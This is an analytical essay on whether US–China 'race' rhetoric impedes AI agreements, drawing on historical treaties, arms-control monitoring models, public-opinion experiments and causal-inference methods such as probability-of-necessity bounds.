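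Threat framing can therefore coexist with cooperation, at least when one government wants something specific and the other can provide it in exchange for something else. The two governments did not need to agree about the danger, and Chinese officials continued to say that the real problem was American demand for drugs. They also did not need much trust, which fits poorly with Xiao's view that Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a precondition.

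We can't conclude from this record that the threats caused the cooperation. China stalled after disputes over the Entity List and Taiwan, paused cooperation after a tariff, and resumed it after concessions or summits. There were too few turning points, and harsh words and harsh measures coincided too often, to tell whether politer presidents would have had to concede less. Liu finds that Biden's quieter diplomacy and Trump's tariffs both got results, but that neither produced enforcement that anyone could properly measure. The critics' most plausible complaint is that threats made cooperation less steady, since the working group might have kept meeting without the February 2025 order and its tariff.

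### Cheap to give and easy to take back

An obvious objection is that China conceded something it hardly needed. Licensing 18 chemicals reduces some companies' sales, but it takes no weapons from the Chinese military and slows no leading industry. A government can make such concessions even to a rival it fears.

China can also withdraw its cooperation. It stalled in 2020 and suspended cooperation in 2022 over disputes outside drug enforcement, then paused it in 2025 over a tariff that Washington had tied to fentanyl. Beijing could also withdraw less openly, by leaving every chemical on its lists but telling local police not to enforce the controls. American officials would have trouble proving this, since overdose deaths rise and fall for many other reasons. China also has a reason to keep the option of stopping, because it has already received a concession once for resuming.

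The Busan deal did include more strategically important measures. China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers badly need, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its own export controls to affiliates of companies already subject to them. So linkage can extend to national-security measures, including the kind of controls that American officials refused to discuss in the AI talks. But both governments only suspended these measures and can reinstate them.

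## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

AI differs from emission targets, a teletype line and controls on chemicals in ways that could matter. Anyone can copy software, private companies write most of it, and a bank and an army may use the same program. The United States and China have made one earlier agreement about something closer to AI, the commitment on commercial cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015.

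### The 2015 commitment on cyber theft

Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets over computer networks, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, so it would not have forbidden even the breach Washington had disclosed that summer, in which hackers took the records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office. American officials believed the hackers were Chinese.

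Rival-threat framing was common at the time. In 2012 Keith Alexander, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), called cyber theft the greatest transfer of wealth in history. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. By August 2015 American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington shortly before his visit, the two sides settled the text, and the administration did not impose the sanctions. The threat of a specific penalty probably did more to produce the agreement than general language about China did.

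The commitment's effect on hacking is uncertain. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment. The cause may have been the criminal charges or Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought military hackers under tighter control. In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior NSA official said China was violating the commitment.

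The agreement needed no inspectors because American companies could look for traces of theft on their own computers. A Chinese company that trained a forbidden AI model would leave no such traces in the United States.

### Comparing the cases

The entries below are rough judgements, and those for AI describe the situation in late 2026.

| | Rival-threat framing at the time | Shared danger | Concession traded | Military advantage given up | Verification needed | Durability |
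|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate announcement, 2014 | Low on climate | Strong | Treaty wording for a published energy goal | None | Little | Talks suspended in 2022; US twice left the Paris Agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | High | Strong | None | None | None | Decades, with upgrades |
| Fentanyl, 2023 | High | Weak | Entity List removal, later a tariff cut | None | Some | Paused in 2025, then resumed |
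| Cyber theft, 2015 | High | Weak | US held back sanctions | Little | Some, by the victims | US alleged breaches by 2018 |
| AI level 1: regular contact | High | Moderate | None announced | None | None | 28-month gap after the first round |
| AI level 2: incident notification | High | Moderate | None announced | Little, though reports reveal weaknesses | Little | Untested |
| AI level 3: joint declarations | High | Moderate | None announced | Little so far | None agreed | Hard to tell, since breaches are hard to see |
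| AI level 4: verified limits | High | Moderate | Unknown, probably large | Possibly large | Extensive | No example |

In the four older cases, neither government gave up a weapon or a military lead, and neither had to open its secret facilities to the other. The first three levels of AI agreement are similar in both respects. Verified limits on AI could require both concessions, so the older cases provide much less evidence about them.

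Rival-threat framing was high in three of the four older cases, and the governments still reached agreements. The level of framing also does not explain well how long the agreements lasted. The climate announcement had the mildest language, yet the climate talks broke down over Taiwan in 2022. The hotline lasted longest, perhaps because it required so little of either side once it was working. The other agreements required a government to keep restraining its own companies or officials.

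### The missing failures

People who argue that rivals can cooperate cite the climate announcement, the hotline and the fentanyl deal because the rivals cooperated in those cases. Choosing cases by their outcome hides the effect of threat narratives on whether rivals cooperate.

Suppose hostile governments tried to reach 30 agreements and succeeded 3 times, while governments on better terms tried 10 times and succeeded 5 times. The success rate would be 10 per cent with hostility and 50 per cent without it. Someone who studied only the eight successes would miss this gap and, finding that three of them came from hostile governments, might conclude that hostility does little harm. Hostility might not be the cause of the gap, though, because hostile governments might have been attempting harder agreements.

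Nobody has a full list of attempted agreements between rivals, partly because officials rarely announce proposals they drop. But some failures are well documented. Sears also studied the most relevant one, the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the materials and plants needed to make atomic bombs, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. At the end of the year ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet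 veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

Critics of race talk might have expected the United States and the Soviet Union to reach an agreement, since they had just won a war as allies and the destruction of two cities had shown everyone the danger of atomic bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which Baruch based his plan, left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch added penalties, so one could blame his more suspicious version for the failure.

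But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that there were more than enough causes for the failure. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American policymakers wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army. The plan also favoured Washington, since the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources early while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium supplies, and that Moscow would have to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue.

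Soviet documents also show how a failed negotiation can look more promising than it was. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which examines the cables, explains the Soviet proposals as a way to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A historian who had only the public proposals might think an agreement had been close. Public proposals for AI talks from Beijing or Washington likewise may not show that either government would accept limits.

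Zaidi and Dafoe list several "distant counterfactuals" in which international control might have succeeded. In one, Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors replace him. In another, the United States and the Soviet Union have equal military power. In a third, policymakers are radically more worried about an arms race, which is close to what critics of race talk want for AI. On this account, a more polite speech from Baruch would not have been enough, and framing could have mattered only as part of a much greater change in outlook.

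The Baruch Plan is one case, and AI differs from the bomb in many ways. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, that knowledge of AI is widespread and that its dangers are harder to see. They also think more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI's military value has no obvious plateau. These differences make agreement on AI look harder. But Zaidi and Dafoe also think today's great powers know more about each other and have fewer directly opposed interests than the superpowers did in 1946.

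### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Failures like this one are normal. Governments rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. They point out that fear of cheating alone cannot explain the rarity, because without this risk a government could remove the fear by letting inspectors look everywhere.

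They set this out in a model in which one country promises not to arm and another monitors it. A country that cheats succeeds in arming with probability *λ* in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Success becomes obvious too, so the cheat loses the benefits of the deal with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving out the lower weight that governments give to later gains, the country keeps its promise if

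(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the new weapon and *k* is the cost of trying to build it.

With invented values of *S* = 10, *λ* = 0.2, *k* = 2 and *G* = 40, the right side is 6, and monitoring has to catch at least half of all attempts. If *G* rises to 50, monitoring has to catch three-quarters. If any monitoring that catches more than 60 per cent would expose the country to attack, a deal is possible when *G* is 40 but not when it is 50.

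Rival-threat framing can therefore matter even for verified limits. Leaders who believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that a short lead in superintelligence would be decisive are assuming a very large *G* and will demand very intrusive monitoring. But the model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, the two governments could reach a deal without trusting each other, however tempting it was to cheat. This result favours neither critics nor realists.

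Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could check them, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.
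- In the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964. Similar talks later succeeded because satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space.
- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons.

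Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this monitoring problem. That is a bold counterfactual, because it assumes that Washington would have been satisfied with disarmament and dropped its wish to overthrow Saddam. Still, the case shows how a threat narrative can make the monitoring problem worse. A government that already expects a rival to cheat will take any refusal of inspections as a sign of guilt, even when the rival is protecting something else.

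AI resembles aircraft more than battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military value, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian products. A data centre is also large, but it looks the same from outside whether it is training a weapon or a shopping assistant. An inspector who could tell the difference might also learn a company's trade secrets or a military's plans.

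A footnote in the paper gives an extreme example, in which the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors didn't have to tell civilian ones from military ones. This would have badly damaged their economies. A low limit on all large-scale AI computing would also be easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't have to separate civilian from military uses, but it would be expensive because it would restrict civilian uses too.

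Better technology can let countries verify an agreement while revealing fewer secrets, as it did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round, the two countries agreed to narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

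Friendlier relations could instead explain that treaty, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds. Coe and Vaynman reply that the negotiators were still arguing about inspections in the last stages, after they had settled the limits. That suggests inspection was a real obstacle, though Gorbachev's wish for better relations may have made his government more willing to see the risks as small.

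All these cases concern limits on weapons, so they are relevant to verified limits on AI but hardly at all to regular talks or joint declarations. They also do not include countries on friendly terms. The model leaves out any country that would not arm even without a deal, because such a country needs no agreement. It would therefore leave out the United States and China if neither wanted a military lead in AI.

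### Too far from the data

None of these cases resembles a world in which the United States and China both have advanced AI and are not rivals over it, so an analyst has to extrapolate from the world we know. King and Zeng (2006) proved in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the further such an inference goes from the observed data, the more it depends on the choice of statistical model. Two models that fit all the observed data may still make completely different predictions about a world without this rivalry.

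For example, suppose someone scores hostility between two governments from 0 to 10 and finds the following chances of agreement in a typical year.

| Hostility | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 9 | 25% |

If the chance rises by five points for every point that hostility falls, it reaches 70 per cent when hostility is zero. If lowering hostility below 6 makes no further difference, because other obstacles such as verification remain, the chance stays at 40 per cent. Both models fit the table perfectly. The 30-point difference between them comes entirely from what each assumes about hostility below 6, where there are no data.

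King and Zeng also devised a test for whether a counterfactual lies beyond the data. It uses the convex hull, which on a flat chart is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the observed points (King and Zeng 2007). A question about a point inside the band calls for interpolation, or filling a gap between known cases, while one about a point outside it calls for extrapolation, which is generally riskier.

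The United States and China have never had a mild rivalry and powerful AI at the same time. Their rivalry was fierce in the 1950s and milder around 2000, but AI was weak in both periods. Today the rivalry is fierce and AI is powerful. The history of the milder years therefore cannot show how the two governments would handle powerful AI if they were on friendly terms.

An analyst who knew exactly how rivalry and AI affect agreements could safely reason about a combination of conditions that has never occurred, but realists and critics of race talk disagree about those effects. A smaller counterfactual, such as the same rivalry with fewer speeches about winning, is much closer to what has actually happened.

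### Choosing the analogy first

People who lack data about a new situation usually compare it with an old one. FPRI (2016), an American think tank, calls this the most common way policymakers use history and describes how one analogy can lead to another. Memories of the First World War influenced American policy in the Balkans in the 1990s, the Balkans influenced the intervention in Libya in 2011, and Libya influenced policy on Syria.

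In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that leaders use analogies to work out what is happening and what to do, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. The Korean War was especially influential. Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea saw North Vietnam as an outside aggressor that American troops could stop, but thought that attacking the North too hard might bring in China. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation, compared the war with France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but persuaded few of his colleagues. Khong found that policymakers tended to choose analogies for superficial similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence.

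The Manhattan Project serves a similar purpose in the AI debate. Comparing AGI to it implies that one country will finish first, that the stakes are those of a world war, and that the government should launch a large programme. Someone who also compares AI to the atomic bomb but thinks of the Baruch Plan will worry more about what happens after the first country succeeds. Someone who prefers the Cold War hotline as a comparison will see accidents as the main problem and talks as the solution. None of these comparisons proves that AI resembles the historical case. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* notes that reasoning by analogy has the same logical weakness whether someone is choosing where to take a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq.

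Analogies can still refute claims that allow no exceptions. The 1987 missile treaty refutes the claim that governments which describe each other as mortal threats cannot accept verified limits, since Ronald Reagan signed it four years after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire." The Baruch Plan's failure refutes the idea that widespread fear of a common danger always produces an agreement. Neither case gives the odds of an AI agreement. Estimating those would require a list of comparable attempts, including the failures, and some reason to think that AI belongs on it.

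The missile sensor suggests a good test for AI. Engineers might build a device that could confirm how a data centre had used its chips without revealing the model or its training data. If both militaries considered it safe and the two governments still refused to discuss limits, the critics' explanation would become much more plausible, though either government might refuse simply because it expected to win.

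## How large could the effect of the framing be?

Historical cases show that rivals can agree while calling each other threats, but not how much more often they would agree if they stopped. Experiments come closer to measuring this. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same rivalry and then ask everyone the same question, so any difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the descriptions.

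### Experiments on the public

The most direct test is a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), described in the survey report's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of about 500 people read nothing else, while three other groups each read a different short news article. The first article quoted a national security official and called for the country to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

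The Center then asked whether people agreed that the United States should make a serious effort to work with China to address the dangers of such a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Article | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Stay ahead of China | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Risks of an arms race | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 51.2% | 15.2% |

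The "stay ahead" article is a fair example of rival-threat framing. Support for cooperation was 2.6 percentage points lower among its readers than among people who read no article, and 5.3 points lower than among readers of the common-humanity article. With groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about six points, so the 2.6-point difference is compatible with both no effect and a fall of almost nine points.

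The Center did report one clear effect, on a different question. Reading about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more investment in military AI "by 27%", but the share who agreed fell only from 49.4 to 46.1 per cent. The 27 per cent appears to be the relative fall in an average score. The score falls from about 0.61 to 0.45 if strong agreement counts as 2, strong disagreement counts as −2 and people who didn't know get the overall average.

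A critic of race talk can fairly object that the control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more article on people who already knew of a race. One article is also much weaker than years of speeches. But people outside experiments hear competing messages and forget most of them. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled earlier experiments on political framing and concluded that its effects are real but limited.

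Some polls seem to show a much larger effect. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53 per cent supported it if other countries developed them first. The sample was 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The second question changes the supposed facts as well as the description, so the 14-point rise is not strictly a framing effect. It also concerns weapons, and in the Center's survey people's views on military AI hardly predicted their views on cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). Many respondents wanted both military AI and cooperation.

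Larger effects appear in experiments about trade. Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China about signing a trade agreement with another country. Some read that this country had a history of breaking its trade promises. Among Americans, that lowered average support by about 30 per cent, compared with people who read nothing about the country's record. Support fell similarly among Chinese respondents, though from a higher starting point. Among Americans who read of broken promises, support did not differ significantly by whether the partner was an ally, an adversary or China.

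Schweinberger's text conveyed a fact as well as a tone. People who learn that a partner cheats have a good reason to doubt its next promise, however politely they are told. If the result carries over to AI, accusations that China breaks its word would reduce support for an agreement more than boasts about winning would. Accusations about other subjects could also reduce support, since Schweinberger found that broken promises on military affairs and human rights made Americans less supportive of a trade deal too.

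In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tried to reduce fear. A security dilemma arises when one country's defensive measures look threatening to another, which then arms itself. In early 2020 and again in mid-2023, Bell and Quek prompted people in the United States and China to consider four things that might calm them: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear deterrence, and the other side's own fear. None of these easily reduced the threat people perceived.

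Alarming people about a rival may therefore be easier than reassuring them. If so, a government that stopped using race talk today would regain less support for cooperation than it could have kept by never using it.

The effect may also differ between the two countries. *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2026) describes parallel experiments in the United States and China. Its 2022 version reported that citizens of the declining power are more critical of economic cooperation than citizens of the rising one. Talk of falling behind the other country might therefore affect Americans more than Chinese people.

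Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China did not depend significantly on whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. But the experiment did not compare a named rival with a friendly country, so it bears only indirectly on the claim about race talk.

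### What the public wants and what officials do

Public hostility does not look like the main obstacle to an AI agreement. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 85 per cent of Americans think a global competition for the most advanced AI is already under way, yet 80 per cent want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 still preferred stricter rules when the question mentioned possibly losing the lead to China. But both polls asked about domestic rules, and voters who want those may not want an agreement with China.

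There is also some evidence that concern about China comes first and later extends to AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry reflects broader views of China. A survey taken at one moment can't establish this, but a realist would expect it.

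Framing AI as a shared danger also faces difficulties in China. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at elite Chinese universities leaned towards cooperation with the United States on AI, but ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, while Americans showed no clear preference.

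No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of race framing on the officials who decide about AI agreements. The public is a weak substitute for these officials, who know more about the subject, have often held their views for years, and read intelligence that a survey cannot reproduce. An official who is privately unmoved by race talk might also oppose a deal to protect their career, because colleagues or members of Congress would call it weak. A survey of private opinions would miss this effect, which may be the most important one.

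*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that growing fear of uncontrolled AI gives countries more room to cooperate, and cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. But it too acknowledges that public concern does not necessarily change policy.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested whether officials and the public respond alike. He collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups' responses differed significantly for only 19 of 162 treatments, or 11.7 per cent. This is weak evidence that the groups respond alike to effective messages, because most of the treatments had no significant effect on either group. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, set aside 23 of the treatments as placebos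 or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites.

Elites and the public responded differently to 12 of the 28 treatments that moved the public and to 19 of the 30 that moved elites. These rates are high partly because picking treatments that worked on one group tends to pick those where chance exaggerated that group's response. Still, they are a reason not to assume that officials would shift by the same 2.6 points as the Center's respondents.

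Experiments on officials are possible. Peez ran a paired experiment on the Ukraine war that included 253 staff members of the US executive branch. Yeung and Xu took the descriptions of the Chinese threat in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* from real statements by the Biden and Trump administrations and randomly varied who delivered them. Researchers could combine the two designs by giving officials real passages about either the AI race or shared dangers, then asking which terms for an incident channel they would approve. A control group that read nothing about a race would correct the main flaw in the Center's study.

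### Counting words in official texts

To link race language to agreements over time, researchers need to know how common that language was, and when. Schweinberger counted how often New York Times articles about US–China trade between 1978 and 2019 used words such as "breaking" and "promises". Their share rose in the years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and kept rising when Trump began the trade war in 2018. A similarly simple count for AI could cover speeches, strategy papers and state media in English and Chinese.

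Studies of AI documents have mostly measured something other than the effect of framing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. Its researchers gathered the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and marked each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI. They then judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly. Overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy, and strong for risks such as unreliable systems and users not knowing how a system works.

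This suggests the two governments did not lack topics to discuss in 2024, when the second round of talks did not happen. The method has limits, though. The researchers did not measure how often independent readers would classify the same passages the same way. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the American ones included a Biden order that Trump has since cancelled. Overlap between the documents also doesn't mean the governments want the same thing, as Guo and Zhang's comparison of the word "safety" in the two languages showed.

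None of this measures race language. To measure it, readers would have to classify each passage by who or what it presents as the danger, without knowing whether talks succeeded that month. Counting the word "race" would not be enough, because a speaker may be warning against one.

### Probability of necessity

Even if researchers overcame these problems and knew how often agreements fail with and without the framing, they would not know whether the framing caused any particular failure. For that, they would need the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an agreement would have followed without the framing, given that the framing was present and no agreement followed.

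The numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose leaders use rival-threat framing in 100 attempts at an agreement, and 80 of them fail. In another 100 attempts without the framing, 60 fail. Assume the framing is as good as randomly assigned, so the two sets of attempts are otherwise alike. Then 60 of the first 100 attempts would have failed without the framing.

Every attempt in the first set belongs to one of four types.

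| Type | With framing | Without framing | Number if the framing prevents the fewest agreements | Number if it prevents the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails anyway | Failure | Failure | 60 | 40 |
| Framing prevents it | Failure | Agreement | 20 | 40 |
| Framing produces it | Agreement | Failure | 0 | 20 |
| Succeeds anyway | Agreement | Agreement | 20 | 0 |

Removing the framing reduces failures from 80 to 60, so the framing must have prevented at least 20 agreements. That is at least 25 per cent of the 80 failures that occurred with the framing.

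Only 40 agreements occur without the framing, so the framing cannot have prevented more than 40. The upper bound is therefore 40/80, or 50 per cent. To reach it, the framing would also have to produce 20 agreements that would otherwise have failed.

In general, if *p* is the failure rate with the framing and *q* the rate without it, the probability of necessity is at least (*p* − *q*)/*p*, or 0 if that is negative, and at most (1 − *q*)/*p*, or 1 if that is greater than 1. Tian and Pearl (2013) derived such bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* and showed when they shrink to a single number. If the framing never helps to produce an agreement, the probability of necessity here is exactly 25 per cent.

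Fear of a rival can lead a government to ask for talks, as it may have done in Washington in 2026. If the average effect stays at 20 points, every agreement that the framing produces means that it must have prevented one more elsewhere. Such examples therefore raise the probability of necessity, even though people usually offer them in defence of threat narratives.

Even at the upper bound, half of the failed negotiations would have failed without the framing, so someone who blamed the framing for a particular failure would be right no more than half the time. The framing can therefore have a large average effect, here a net reduction of 20 agreements per 100 attempts, even when the evidence that it caused any particular failure is weak.

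A small average effect would still leave much uncertainty about whether the framing caused a particular failure. If removing the framing cut failures only from 80 to 77 per cent, the probability that it caused a given failure could be anywhere from about 4 to 29 per cent. The upper bound is high because the framing could prevent many agreements while producing almost as many others.

The bounds also assume that the framing was present. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that if this is uncertain, one should multiply the bounds by the probability that the framing was present, given the failure. If a historian is 60 per cent sure that the race framing had reached the people who decided against a second round of AI talks, the range of 25–50 per cent falls to 15–30 per cent.

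Measuring other factors can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose that half of the attempts take place during intense rivalry, where 100 per cent fail with the framing and 90 per cent without it. The other half take place during mild rivalry, where the rates are 60 and 30 per cent. The overall rates are still 80 and 60 per cent. But during intense rivalry every attempt with the framing fails, so the framing cannot have produced any agreements and must have prevented exactly 10 agreements per 100 attempts. This lowers the overall upper bound from 50 to about 44 per cent.

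### An effect that isn't there

Leaders talk more about threats when relations are bad, which is also when agreements tend to fail. A second invented example shows how much this can distort the calculation.

Suppose there are 200 periods, half with intense rivalry and half with mild rivalry. Leaders use the threat framing in 90 per cent of the intense periods and 30 per cent of the mild ones. Agreement fails in 90 per cent of the intense periods and 40 per cent of the mild ones, whether or not leaders use the framing.

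| | Periods with framing | Failures | Periods without framing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Mild rivalry | 30 | 12 | 70 | 28 |
| All | 120 | 93 (77.5%) | 80 | 37 (46.25%) |

Failure is 31 percentage points more common with the framing, a wider gap than in the first example, even though the framing has no effect. Putting these totals into the formula would give a probability of necessity between 40 and 69 per cent, when the true figure is zero.

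The mistake is visible in the rows of the table. With or without the framing, 90 per cent of intense periods fail, as do 40 per cent of mild periods. If the framing mattered, each row would show a higher failure rate with it than without it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure rivalry without using speeches, for example by counting tariffs, sanctions, arms sales to Taiwan and dangerous military encounters. They could then compare periods that were equally tense but had different amounts of race talk. The most useful periods would be those when relations were bad but leaders spoke mildly, or the reverse. Changes in language that had nothing to do with relations, such as those caused by a change of speechwriter, would help even more.

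Researchers should also measure rivalry before the speeches whose effect they want to estimate, because the framing can intensify the rivalry. If talk of keeping a lead helped bring about chip controls, and the controls made relations worse, comparing equally tense periods would hide that part of the damage.

The larger problem is that there are too few past cases to study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 80 and 60 per cent, researchers would need about 80 periods with the framing and 80 without it. There were only 12 quarters from Woodside to Shenzhen, and race talk was common in nearly all of them. Including other subjects and other pairs of rivals would add cases, but those cases would be less like AI.

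### Asking experts and playing it out

Expert elicitation, the systematic collection of specialists' numerical judgements, could at least make the disagreement precise. Researchers could ask Chinese and American specialists how likely a second round of AI talks was in late 2024, first as events stood and then without race talk but with the same election, chip controls and dispute over Taiwan. A realist might answer 20 and 22 per cent, and a critic 20 and 50. The two could then argue about the 28-point difference between their second estimates. These estimates would still be opinions, and hindsight and loyalty to theories affect experts' views of alternative histories.

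Such numbers can also change with the wording. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being a US president who must decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. They gave higher probabilities than the other participants to four kinds of US–China cooperation within 100 years. Their estimate was 28 per cent, against 23, for mutual inspections of AI laboratories, and 48 per cent, against 39, for an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The sample is tiny, but a threatening story about a rival made cooperation seem more likely to these participants, which is the opposite of what critics of race talk would predict.

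Forecasters could also make conditional forecasts about future agreements. They could estimate the chance of a working incident channel by the end of 2027 if American officials mostly stop describing AI as a race, and the chance if they don't. The prospect of being scored encourages honesty, but only the forecast whose condition is met can ever be scored.

A conditional forecast also doesn't estimate a causal effect. If Washington drops race talk, relations have probably already improved. In the example with 200 periods, a perfect forecaster would correctly predict failure 77.5 per cent of the time with the framing and 46.25 per cent without it, but the difference would not be an effect of the framing. Fixing more conditions, such as the tariff truce and the chip rules, would help, but each added condition makes it less likely that events will match the question.

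Organisers of policy simulations can assign the framing at random. Teams of former officials play Washington and Beijing, and every team gets the same facts, but half of the games open with a briefing about winning a race and half with one about a shared danger. The organisers record which agreements the teams reach. Because each game yields only one result, detecting a difference between agreement rates of 80 and 60 per cent would take about 160 games. The players would also know that no voter or general would punish them, and the designers' guesses about what each side gains would influence the outcome.

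A handful of games could still show how the framing works. Observers could record whether a team turns down an incident channel because it doubts the other side's reports or because it worries about looking weak. They could then look for the same reasons in real officials' papers.
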